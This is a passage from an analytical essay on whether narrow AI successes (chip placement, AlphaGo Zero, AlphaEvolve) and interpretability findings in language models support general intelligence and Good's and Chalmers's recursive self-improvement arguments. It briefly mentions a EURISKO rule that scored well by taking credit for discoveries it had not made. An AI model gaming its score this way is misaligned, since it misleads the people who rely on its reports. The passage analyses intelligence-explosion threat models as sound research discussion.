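Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the critics hadn't tested the real method. Cheng and colleagues had left out pre-training, in which the program is trained on other chip blocks before it arranges the target block. On one test chip, a program without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in six. The critics had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped some training too early,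 and tested on older chip technologies. Goldie and colleagues added that Google had used their layouts in three generations of its AI chips, 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. *Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum in 2024 that left its claims in place.

In a later revision of their assessment, Cheng and colleagues answered most of these complaints. They started from the pre-trained program that Google released in August 2024, used more computing power, trained it for twice as long and included newer chip technologies. Annealing and human experts still did better than the program. Cheng and colleagues also objected that, as of November 2025, the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were not fully available.

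Both sides have something at stake, since Goldie and colleagues invented Google's method and Kahng helped develop one of the methods Google claimed to beat. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, because it would be expensive to make chips with bad layouts just to defend a research paper. But it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse. The public tests compare the methods, but not on the secret designs that Google's method was built for.

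Even if all of Google's claims are right, they show only that the program's experience carries over from some chip blocks to others, which is much weaker than premise 4. If Cheng and colleagues are right, simulated annealing, which nobody considers intelligent, does the job better than Google's program. Annealing can also plan delivery routes and school timetables, so a method can work in many domains without having general intelligence.

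### AlphaGo Zero

The success Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about most was in Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself.

The program has a single neural network, which starts with random settings. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. Before each move in training, the program explores 1,600 continuations, concentrating on those the network rates highly. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone would. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the results of the search and its estimates are closer to the actual outcome. The improved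 network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It played that match on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, but training required far more computing power. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each search takes 0.4 seconds, one such machine would have needed about 12 years to play the training games.

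Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published his essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. In it, he considered the program evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, the need for accumulated human knowledge and specialised components from many companies would prevent rapid gains. But AlphaGo Zero became stronger after discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go, and a single laboratory built it with a simpler design than its predecessor's. Yudkowsky agreed that it was not a general AI, but argued that a narrow system shouldn't have progressed like this if progress had to be slow and domain-specific even for general systems.

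He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress. The result could still support his view over Hanson's. If it had a probability of only 0.1 on his view but 0.02 on Hanson's, it would favour his view by five to one.

Hanson answered that computer scientists had for a long time already had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than we do, and linear regression makes better predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected many others to follow. But most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways, and he thought a system able to do nearly every job in the economy would need a great deal of such detail. He wanted statistics on many software projects to find out whether AI produces bigger and more general advances than other software.

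Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree largely about what Hanson's view implied. If it implied that even a strong Go program needs a lot of human knowledge, AlphaGo Zero's success was a surprise, and 0.1 might be a fair estimate of its probability on his view. If his view allowed simple tools to win at single tasks, 0.4 is more reasonable. If the probability on Yudkowsky's view was 0.5, the success would raise confidence in that view from 50 per cent to 83 per cent in the first case, but only to 56 per cent in the second.

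The figures are invented, but the gap between them reflects the real disagreement. Hanson's argument from modules was about systems that do a wide range of tasks, so the higher probability is fairer to him. However, one reader of the exchange objected that earlier game programs were themselves complicated combinations of parts, and that a single tool had now replaced much of that detail.

### A narrow player from a broad method

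In December 2017, DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and called the result AlphaZero. The researchers removed a shortcut that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, because chess lacks that symmetry. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

MuZero, from 2019, could plan ahead without being given the rules. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out which position follows each move, but MuZero learns to predict the consequences that matter for its decisions, such as future rewards. It played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero, and achieved record results on a set of 57 Atari video games. It still needed an enormous number of games and an external measure of how well it had done.

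Success at Go, chess and Atari is better evidence of breadth than success at Go alone, because a method that relied on special features of Go would probably have failed at chess, and one that relied on features of board games would have failed at Atari. But the three successes aren't independent evidence, since the programs share most of their design and came from the same laboratory. After AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, another success at a similar board game would have surprised few people.

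The breadth of a training method is also easy to confuse with that of the player it produces, but a broad method can produce a narrow player. DeepMind used AlphaZero's training method for several games but trained a separate network for each, and the chess network is useless for shogi.

For premise 4, the breadth of the method matters more, but that breadth is limited. AlphaZero suits games in which both players can see the whole position, and in which a computer can play millions of games and always tell who won. In 2022 DeepMind adapted it into AlphaTensor, a program that searches for faster ways of multiplying matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaTensor a "specialist" because its designers customised it for that one problem.

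### Why skill at one task proves so little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a more general reason for caution. People can use general abilities to become good at chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a machine would need something like the whole of human reasoning to play chess well. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that they were wrong, and they learned little about human thought from it.

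Chollet suggests that we mistakenly infer general intelligence from a program's skill at one task because the same inference works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. A chess program may have got its skill from engineers who knew how to solve the problem. In that case, Chollet says, the general intelligence belongs to the engineers, and their program is no more intelligent than the paper someone writes a proof on.

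The same can also be true of programs that learn, because skill can come from data as well as from built-in knowledge. Chollet imagines a program with a table that lists a vast number of situations in a video game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action listed there. With enough entries it could play superbly, though it would have hardly any ability to deal with something new. One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 and beat top players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

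Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero is impressive for how little knowledge of Go it started with, but not for how much it learned from each game. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, while AlphaGo Zero needed millions. Yudkowsky was more impressed that it took three days to overtake centuries of human study. A fast computer can make up for inefficient learning when it can simulate games quickly, but not when each attempt requires building a bridge.

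Skill at one task can be evidence of general ability, though Chollet's argument shows that it isn't proof. If two programs become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 games and the other after five million, the first has probably learned something that will help it elsewhere.

Optimising for a single score can also produce broad ability if the environment is varied enough. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, but it produced human intelligence. Developers first train a language model mostly to predict the next piece of a text, and doing this well across millions of texts requires some grasp of law, cookery and programming. So whether a system can score well without learning much matters more than whether the score is narrow.

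### AlphaEvolve and its successors

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) goes from general ability to specific skill, the direction that Chollet's argument allows. It applies language models with broad knowledge to narrow design problems. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a first version of the code and a program that scores each attempt. The language models suggest changes to the code, and the program scores the new versions. AlphaEvolve keeps the best ones, along with some variety, as the starting point for further changes.

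AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49 (7 × 7), which came from applying a 1969 method twice. That method multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on about 50 open mathematical problems, and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

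In AlphaEvolve, the language models' existing knowledge carried over. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, AlphaEvolve doesn't train them on the problem it is trying to solve. EURISKO needed 146 concepts before it could design a fleet, whereas AlphaEvolve's users in a later mathematical project gave it only short problem statements, without hints, according to *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). But human experts then checked the results and filled in missing arguments.

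The same approach can also design search programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve sometimes evolved a program that searches for a good mathematical object, instead of evolving the object itself. The evaluator ran each program for a fixed time and scored the best object it found. The language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, therefore had to produce only the search method, which an ordinary computer could then run with little compute.

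This kind of success depends on a score that a computer can check. The Zarankiewicz problem asks how many ones you can put in a grid of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden pattern. Finding a good grid is hard, but a program can count the ones and look for the pattern almost immediately. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that many algorithms are similarly easy to test and hard to invent. If a test takes a second, a computer can run 100,000 of them in about 28 hours. If each test takes a month of building and measuring, running that many one after another would take over 8,000 years. For many important designs, such as a school curriculum, people don't agree on how to score the result.

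A score can also be easy to check but fail to measure what the designers want. One rule in EURISKO scored almost perfectly because it was recorded as the source of discoveries it hadn't made. Part of the dispute over chip layout is whether a layout that does well on a quickly computed score makes a good chip.

Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version and tests it on AlphaEvolve's own problems, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several more from 2026, including KernelFoundry, which writes programs for graphics chips. Some successors add specialised knowledge. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) criticises AlphaEvolve for having "no notion of geographic space" and describes a version that looks up geographical research before each round of changes. Hanson would expect both developments, since he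 thinks good ideas spread and strong performance needs a lot of detail. However, the broad language model stays the same when someone replaces the geographical library with a chemical one.

AlphaEvolve is therefore better evidence for premise 4 than the fleets, the antenna or the Go program. On the narrow view, it would be surprising for one system to design matrix methods, encryption software and schedules without separate training for each. But all of these are programs that a computer can score quickly, so the successes don't show that AlphaEvolve could design a good hospital.

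### What Hanson and Yudkowsky made of later systems

By 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He was unpleasantly surprised that systems with such simple architectures could generalise, and that they improved so quickly with more computing power. For example, the 2020 language model GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 from the year before, but over 100 times as many adjustable numbers. It could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not, often after seeing only a few examples.

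By Hanson's standard, great skill at one task suggests little, while a broad set of skills suggests much more. In 2017 he also agreed with a reader on what would count against his view: either a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. There is still no such consensus, but language models come close to providing such a record. Their skills are much broader than AlphaGo Zero's, and their basic architecture is short enough for one programmer to write out.

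Hanson could reply that the complexity is now in the training data and in what the network learns from it. If so, he was right that a broad system needs a lot of detail, but wrong to expect that people would have to build most of it piece by piece. That would still be a considerable success for Yudkowsky's side, since one learner would have produced the modules.

Some readers think the record fits equally well with Drexler's picture of many AI services, in which companies can sell specialised products built from very general components. Google, for example, replaced the hand-built grammar analysis in its translation service with a trained network, but the product remained a translation service. If these readers are right, progress in general methods isn't evidence about whether the most capable AI will be one system or many.

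Yudkowsky saw that the success of simple architectures also changed his earlier account of recursive self-improvement. If more computing power is enough to bring a system to an interesting level of ability, machines might reach roughly human ability without redesigning themselves, and then stay near that level for a while before any intelligence explosion.

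## How one training process produces many internal parts

Hanson wrote in 2017 that the best evidence about whether broad abilities need complex systems would be how complex systems with broad abilities turn out to be. At the time, the human brain was the only clear example of such a system. Language models can now write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems. Researchers can record every signal inside these models and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

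A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. In the first stage of training, a program checks which token actually came next and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Developers later train the same weights for other goals, such as writing programs that pass tests, again by scoring the output and adjusting the weights.

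The architecture is uniform too. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens, that have nearly the same design. In each layer, one part moves information between tokens and another works on each token separately. The second part consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. Before training, no layer is specialised for French or arithmetic.

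None of this shows what the weights contain after training. Training, like natural selection, is a simple process whose products may be very complicated. For example, there are about half a million sums of two whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less. A network could store every answer separately, or the same architecture could learn the method that children learn, which needs only a table of 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. To find out which method a model uses, someone has to look inside it.

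### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that matter for arithmetic in four language models, using problems such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on one problem and replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer hardly changed, the component wasn't important for that problem. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, a small set of components accounted for 96 per cent of performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

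Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more probable. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron has to compute 226 − 68. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers below 165, then only the correct answer, 158, satisfies all three.

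Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types like these. They chose the types themselves, and a neuron needed only about a 60 per cent overlap with a rule to count as following it, so some of the labels are rough. But the labels do predict which problems the neurons matter most for. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, while accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because several unrelated rules contribute to each answer.

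The rules also develop gradually. The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from different stages of training, and later copies contained more of the final rules. The researchers found no sign that the model had first used a different method and then abandoned it.

They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised list of answers. The distinction between heuristics and an algorithm may be less sharp than this suggests. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, including two of the same four, and found that the models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle where a full turn is 10, the number 36 is at six-tenths of a turn and 59 at nine-tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, the position of every number ending in 5. A neuron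 that seems to follow a rule about last digits might be one small part of this calculation.

The models Nikankin and colleagues studied also treat a number such as 226 as one token. Children's methods depend on separating the digits, so a model that processes numbers digit by digit might learn quite different methods from the ones these models learned.

### Narrow parts with many uses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a part of a model that handles only one-digit sums can be useful in unexpected contexts. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by building a substitute that imitates it using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name. They traced how the features affect one another, then checked the results by changing the matching activity in the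 real model.

To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the total is near 92 and separately works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these two results give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that don't mention addition. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a list of references, the feature helped the model predict when volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

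This part does a narrow job in a wide range of subjects. It gives limited support to premise 4, the claim that strength in one domain carries over to others. A model that gets better at one-digit sums may get better at reading astronomical tables, but only because those tables involve such sums. We wouldn't expect it to improve at tasks that don't involve them, such as writing love letters.

Other parts combine in sequence. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas, which then helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer in parallel.

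Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. The remaining prompts might involve similar parts in larger numbers, or tangles like Thompson's evolved circuit, with no parts a person could name.

### Whether ability grows one skill at a time

A model made of many learned parts might become more capable as training adds more of them. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first.

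The hypothesis has to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as developers make it larger. Suppose each use of a missing skill adds the same amount of error, and the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After the model has learned n skills, the error that remains comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

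remaining error ∝ n^−α

If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of skills halves the remaining error. If a network's size limits how many skills it can hold, the error falls smoothly as size increases, even though the network either has each skill or lacks it. Similarly, a city's total electricity use can change smoothly even though every lamp is either on or off.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial tasks built to contain separate skills. For real language models, they computed the gradient for each of the model's predictions, which shows how the weights would have to change to improve that prediction. Predictions with similar gradients probably depend on the same weights, so the researchers grouped them and treated each group as a skill. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed the expected curve, though the researchers called this finding tentative. The finding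 is weak evidence that the skills are separate, since a grouping method will produce groups even if the skills blend into one another.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the hypothesis predicts the effect of network size well, but usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training. In Michaud's account, a network learns a skill once it has been trained on enough examples of it, so rarer skills take proportionally longer. When α is 0.5, learning four times as many skills includes learning some that are an eighth as common, so it takes eight times as much training. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which each skill starts to improve when the one before it is finished. Common training methods take steps of similar size even when the signal is weak, so rare skills needn't take longer than common ones. Learning four times as many skills then takes only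 four times as much training, which seems closer to published results.

Both versions are incomplete. If a skill's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, they predict that larger networks should hardly improve, which is wrong. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) also describes learning as a series of jumps between sets of heuristics, but does not make the assumption about frequencies.

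This account of learning would fit Hanson's view in one respect, because most progress would come from a huge number of small additions, each less useful than the last. But the same training process would produce all of them.

### Experts without a subject

Some language models have parts called experts, which sounds like the team of specialists that critics of general intelligence describe. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains several alternative blocks of neurons, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

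Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts in each, and its router chooses two experts per layer for every token. It has about 47 billion weights but uses about 13 billion of them for each token. The eight experts in a layer allow 28 pairs, so there are about 10^46 possible routes through the model.

Developers don't assign subjects to the experts. The router and the experts start with random weights and learn together, and developers often penalise routers that overuse a few experts, because idle ones waste hardware. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared how the router handled different kinds of text. They found no obvious division by topic, and the router distributed biology and philosophy papers among the experts in almost the same proportions. Some routing did follow the form of the text. For example, the spaces that indent computer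 code often went to the same experts.

How much experts specialise depends partly on the model's design. OLMoE, a 2024 model with 64 smaller experts in each layer, uses some of them much more for scientific papers or code than for other text. But even these experts contribute to only one layer's processing of a token, so none of them could write a paper or a program alone. A list of a model's experts therefore describes how its designers arranged its weights, not what mental abilities it has.

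### The fractured skull

Even when two networks do exactly the same thing, one may be much better organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares tiny networks that each draw a single picture. One draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they found interesting and a program bred variations of them. The researchers trained a second network to draw the same skull with gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks.

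The two networks produce almost identical pictures but differ internally. In the evolved network, changing one weight can open and close the skull's mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the picture in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network fractured, because it builds one thing from several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because each weight affects things that ought to be separate. They suspect that large models have the same fault, and that it makes them worse at handling new situations, being creative and continuing to learn.

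The findings on arithmetic partly fit this suspicion. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, even though addition and subtraction are closely related. A model that uses one method to do a sum and another to explain it also seems rather fractured.

But the skull is a poor test of what happens in a language model. The second network was trained on a single picture in which the mouth never moved, so treating the mouth as a unit had no benefit. A language model is trained on millions of different sentences that involve mouths. The two skulls also differ in more than the training method, since Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and could choose pictures that varied in interesting ways. The experiment shows that a network can produce good output without being well organised, but it can't show how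 badly organised a particular language model is.

### A shared workspace

The way language models handle translation counts against an extreme version of the fracture hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. The replacement had to be several times stronger than normal to work, and English was still privileged as the default. But the model clearly doesn't handle the three languages entirely separately, and it shared more features between languages than a smaller model did.

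In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more general kind of sharing. They looked for activity that makes a model likely to use a certain word, either immediately or later. For each word in the vocabulary, they measured the average effect of small changes in activity across a thousand texts, which gave them a direction of activity for that word. J-space is their name for the space of activity that a few of these directions can describe.

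The J-space does more than prepare words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in its J-space although the question doesn't contain the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several processes were using the same information. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacements. The method worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

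Much of the model's processing does not depend on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it labelled the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across most of the middle layers, reduced its success on two-step questions almost to zero, but it could still classify reviews as positive or negative and answer many multiple-choice questions.

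This resembles Clark Barrett's answer to Fodor's input problem, in which modules read from a shared workspace and nothing has to sort the information first. The similarity to brains is limited. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules with specific functions. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain, and their colleagues point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Nobody could therefore remove it from the model as a separate part.

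That commentary, which Anthropic invited, also contains an independent check. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a space of this kind, but not of every detail Gurnee and colleagues reported.

### Where the system ends

Removing the J-space reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote down the steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text stored results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. So part of what a model needs for reasoning can be outside its weights.

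ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much this can matter. To play, a model needs a harness, a program that shows it the game's state, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window.

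| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run in the Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the improvement to the same two changes, keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation.

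Most of the reported difference between Astra's and Sol's scores remains when both models use the same harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol got that score in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that those two earlier models each scored less than half a per cent.

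Other companies can build harnesses too. Strands Agents, an open-source project, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the project's own harness, compared with 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. The developers were assessing their own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games. If the result holds up, an outside group could supply what the model was missing without changing its weights.

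The credit can't be divided between Astra and its harness, any more than between an engineer and her handbook. The Adapter contains no knowledge of the puzzles and couldn't solve one alone. It is like one of Yudkowsky's organs rather than a tool for one kind of puzzle, because memory helps with almost every long task. In a third harness, which let Astra run its own code, Astra made the specialised tools itself. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols, so a count of the system's parts before the game would not have included any of these programs.

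ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. But when Astra ran in the Adapter, it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels, so it didn't succeed by trying everything.

### Tools, organs and who makes them

Language models contain some parts that behave like Hanson's tools and others that behave like Yudkowsky's organs. When one type of arithmetic rule was switched off, the model kept about two-thirds of its accuracy on the affected problems, just as a workshop can still do most jobs without one of its tools. Suppressing the J-space almost eliminated two-step reasoning, as we would expect if many tasks depend on one shared resource.

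Hanson expected broad systems to contain a lot of detail, and these networks do. The models Nikankin and colleagues studied use thousands of neurons for a single operation on numbers below 1,000. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study a fairly small model and could still explain only a minority of what they examined. No one has found a single compact mechanism in these networks that explains everything they can do.

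But a single training process produced all of these parts. Nobody at Meta, which made Llama, wrote the rule for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and the people who wrote the training text didn't have to know any of the rules. This fits Yudkowsky's side of the argument, in which one general learner produces the modules.

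## Whether designing better AI raises ability as a whole

If one training process produces all the parts of a language model, a machine that improved that process might improve all the parts at once. Premise 5, the claim that a system that designs well can redesign itself, therefore matters much more for such models than for cars. But designing AI is only one kind of design, and a machine might become excellent at it without getting much better at anything else.

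### Good's argument and the assumption it needs

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated 1965) gave the classic argument for premise 5. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

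The first step in Good's argument is hard to dispute because it follows from his definition. Anything that beats us at every intellectual activity also beats us at designing machines. For the same reason, the argument can't start from a narrow success. He reasoned from all intellectual activities to one of them, and a program that has only designed an excellent antenna doesn't meet his definition.

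Even a machine that met Good's standard might not cause an intelligence explosion. Good compared the machine with one person at a time, but thousands of people work on today's best machines, and a machine could outdo each of them without outdoing all of them together. Running many copies might solve that problem. Good also gave no reason to think that the next machine would be much better, or that the one after it would improve by as much.

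In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explicitly stated the missing assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis. It says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence will have grown more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence will never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow.

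These figures depend on intelligence being a quantity that can be multiplied, which critics of premise 3 deny. Chalmers therefore gave a second version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only some ability G that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another ability H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning.

G amplifies itself under two conditions. We must be able to build a machine with more of G than we have, say δ times as much. And whenever one machine has more of G than another, the best machine it can build must exceed the best that the other can build by at least the same ratio. If each machine then builds the best successor it can,

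G(next machine) ≥ δ × G(this machine)

and G grows exponentially from one generation to the next. For H to grow too, it has to correlate with G. Chalmers required only that a high enough level of G guarantees any level of H you choose. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, for example, it takes 73 generations instead of 49.

This correlation condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose scientific ability rises by one point each time programming ability grows tenfold. The condition holds, because enough programming ability will still produce any level of scientific ability. But if programming ability grows by 10 per cent a generation, scientific ability gains a point only every 24 generations or so. Programming ability therefore explodes while scientific ability makes steady progress, unless the generations also become much shorter.

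Chalmers's second version shows that premise 5 doesn't need premise 3, because G can be any measurable ability. It still needs something like premise 4, because the explosion stays within one skill unless other skills improve with it. Chalmers called the strength of these correlations an open question, though he suspected they would be strong enough to matter. He also pointed out that a machine that is good at design can build other machines with abilities it lacks.

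### Rocket cars

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet enough that Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024) objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that growth would continue through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. Turing's machines also couldn't design anything, so they are a poor example of design ability amplifying itself.

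Comparisons between people can also mislead us about how hard it is to design a better mind. Good (1962) thought that a machine with a baby's latent intelligence might cost many times as much as a machine with a small lizard's, but that a small percentage more would be enough for a baby Newton. People could then teach this machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explained what is wrong with this kind of reasoning through an analogy with a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look alike, but some can reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, which is still slower than the slowest of them. The similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't mean that yours will soon be racing along once it reaches two miles an hour. A slow car in the yard may just have a broken fuel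 tank, which you could fix in an afternoon because someone has already designed a fast car and built nearly all of it. Your own car needs a better design, which might take two centuries.

An ordinary baby and the baby Newton may have the same basic brain design, with fewer faults in Newton's brain. Harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in intelligence even if the design were very hard to improve. The small physical difference between two human brains is therefore weak evidence that designers could easily achieve the same gain in intelligence.

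A reader asked Grace whether computers might also quickly become better instances of an existing design. She thought it would be strange for a field that gets so much effort to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Something like this does happen, though, as when GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights in a harness that preserved its reasoning. That improvement is closer to fixing a faulty copy of an existing design than to creating a new design.

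A machine that is good at repairs could improve AI very quickly, but only until there is nothing left to repair. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's heaviest calculations. If these already run at 50 per cent of the best possible efficiency, their speed can at most double. Many generations of improvement would also require skill at new designs, and skill at repairs is weak evidence of that.

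### Why growth might slow

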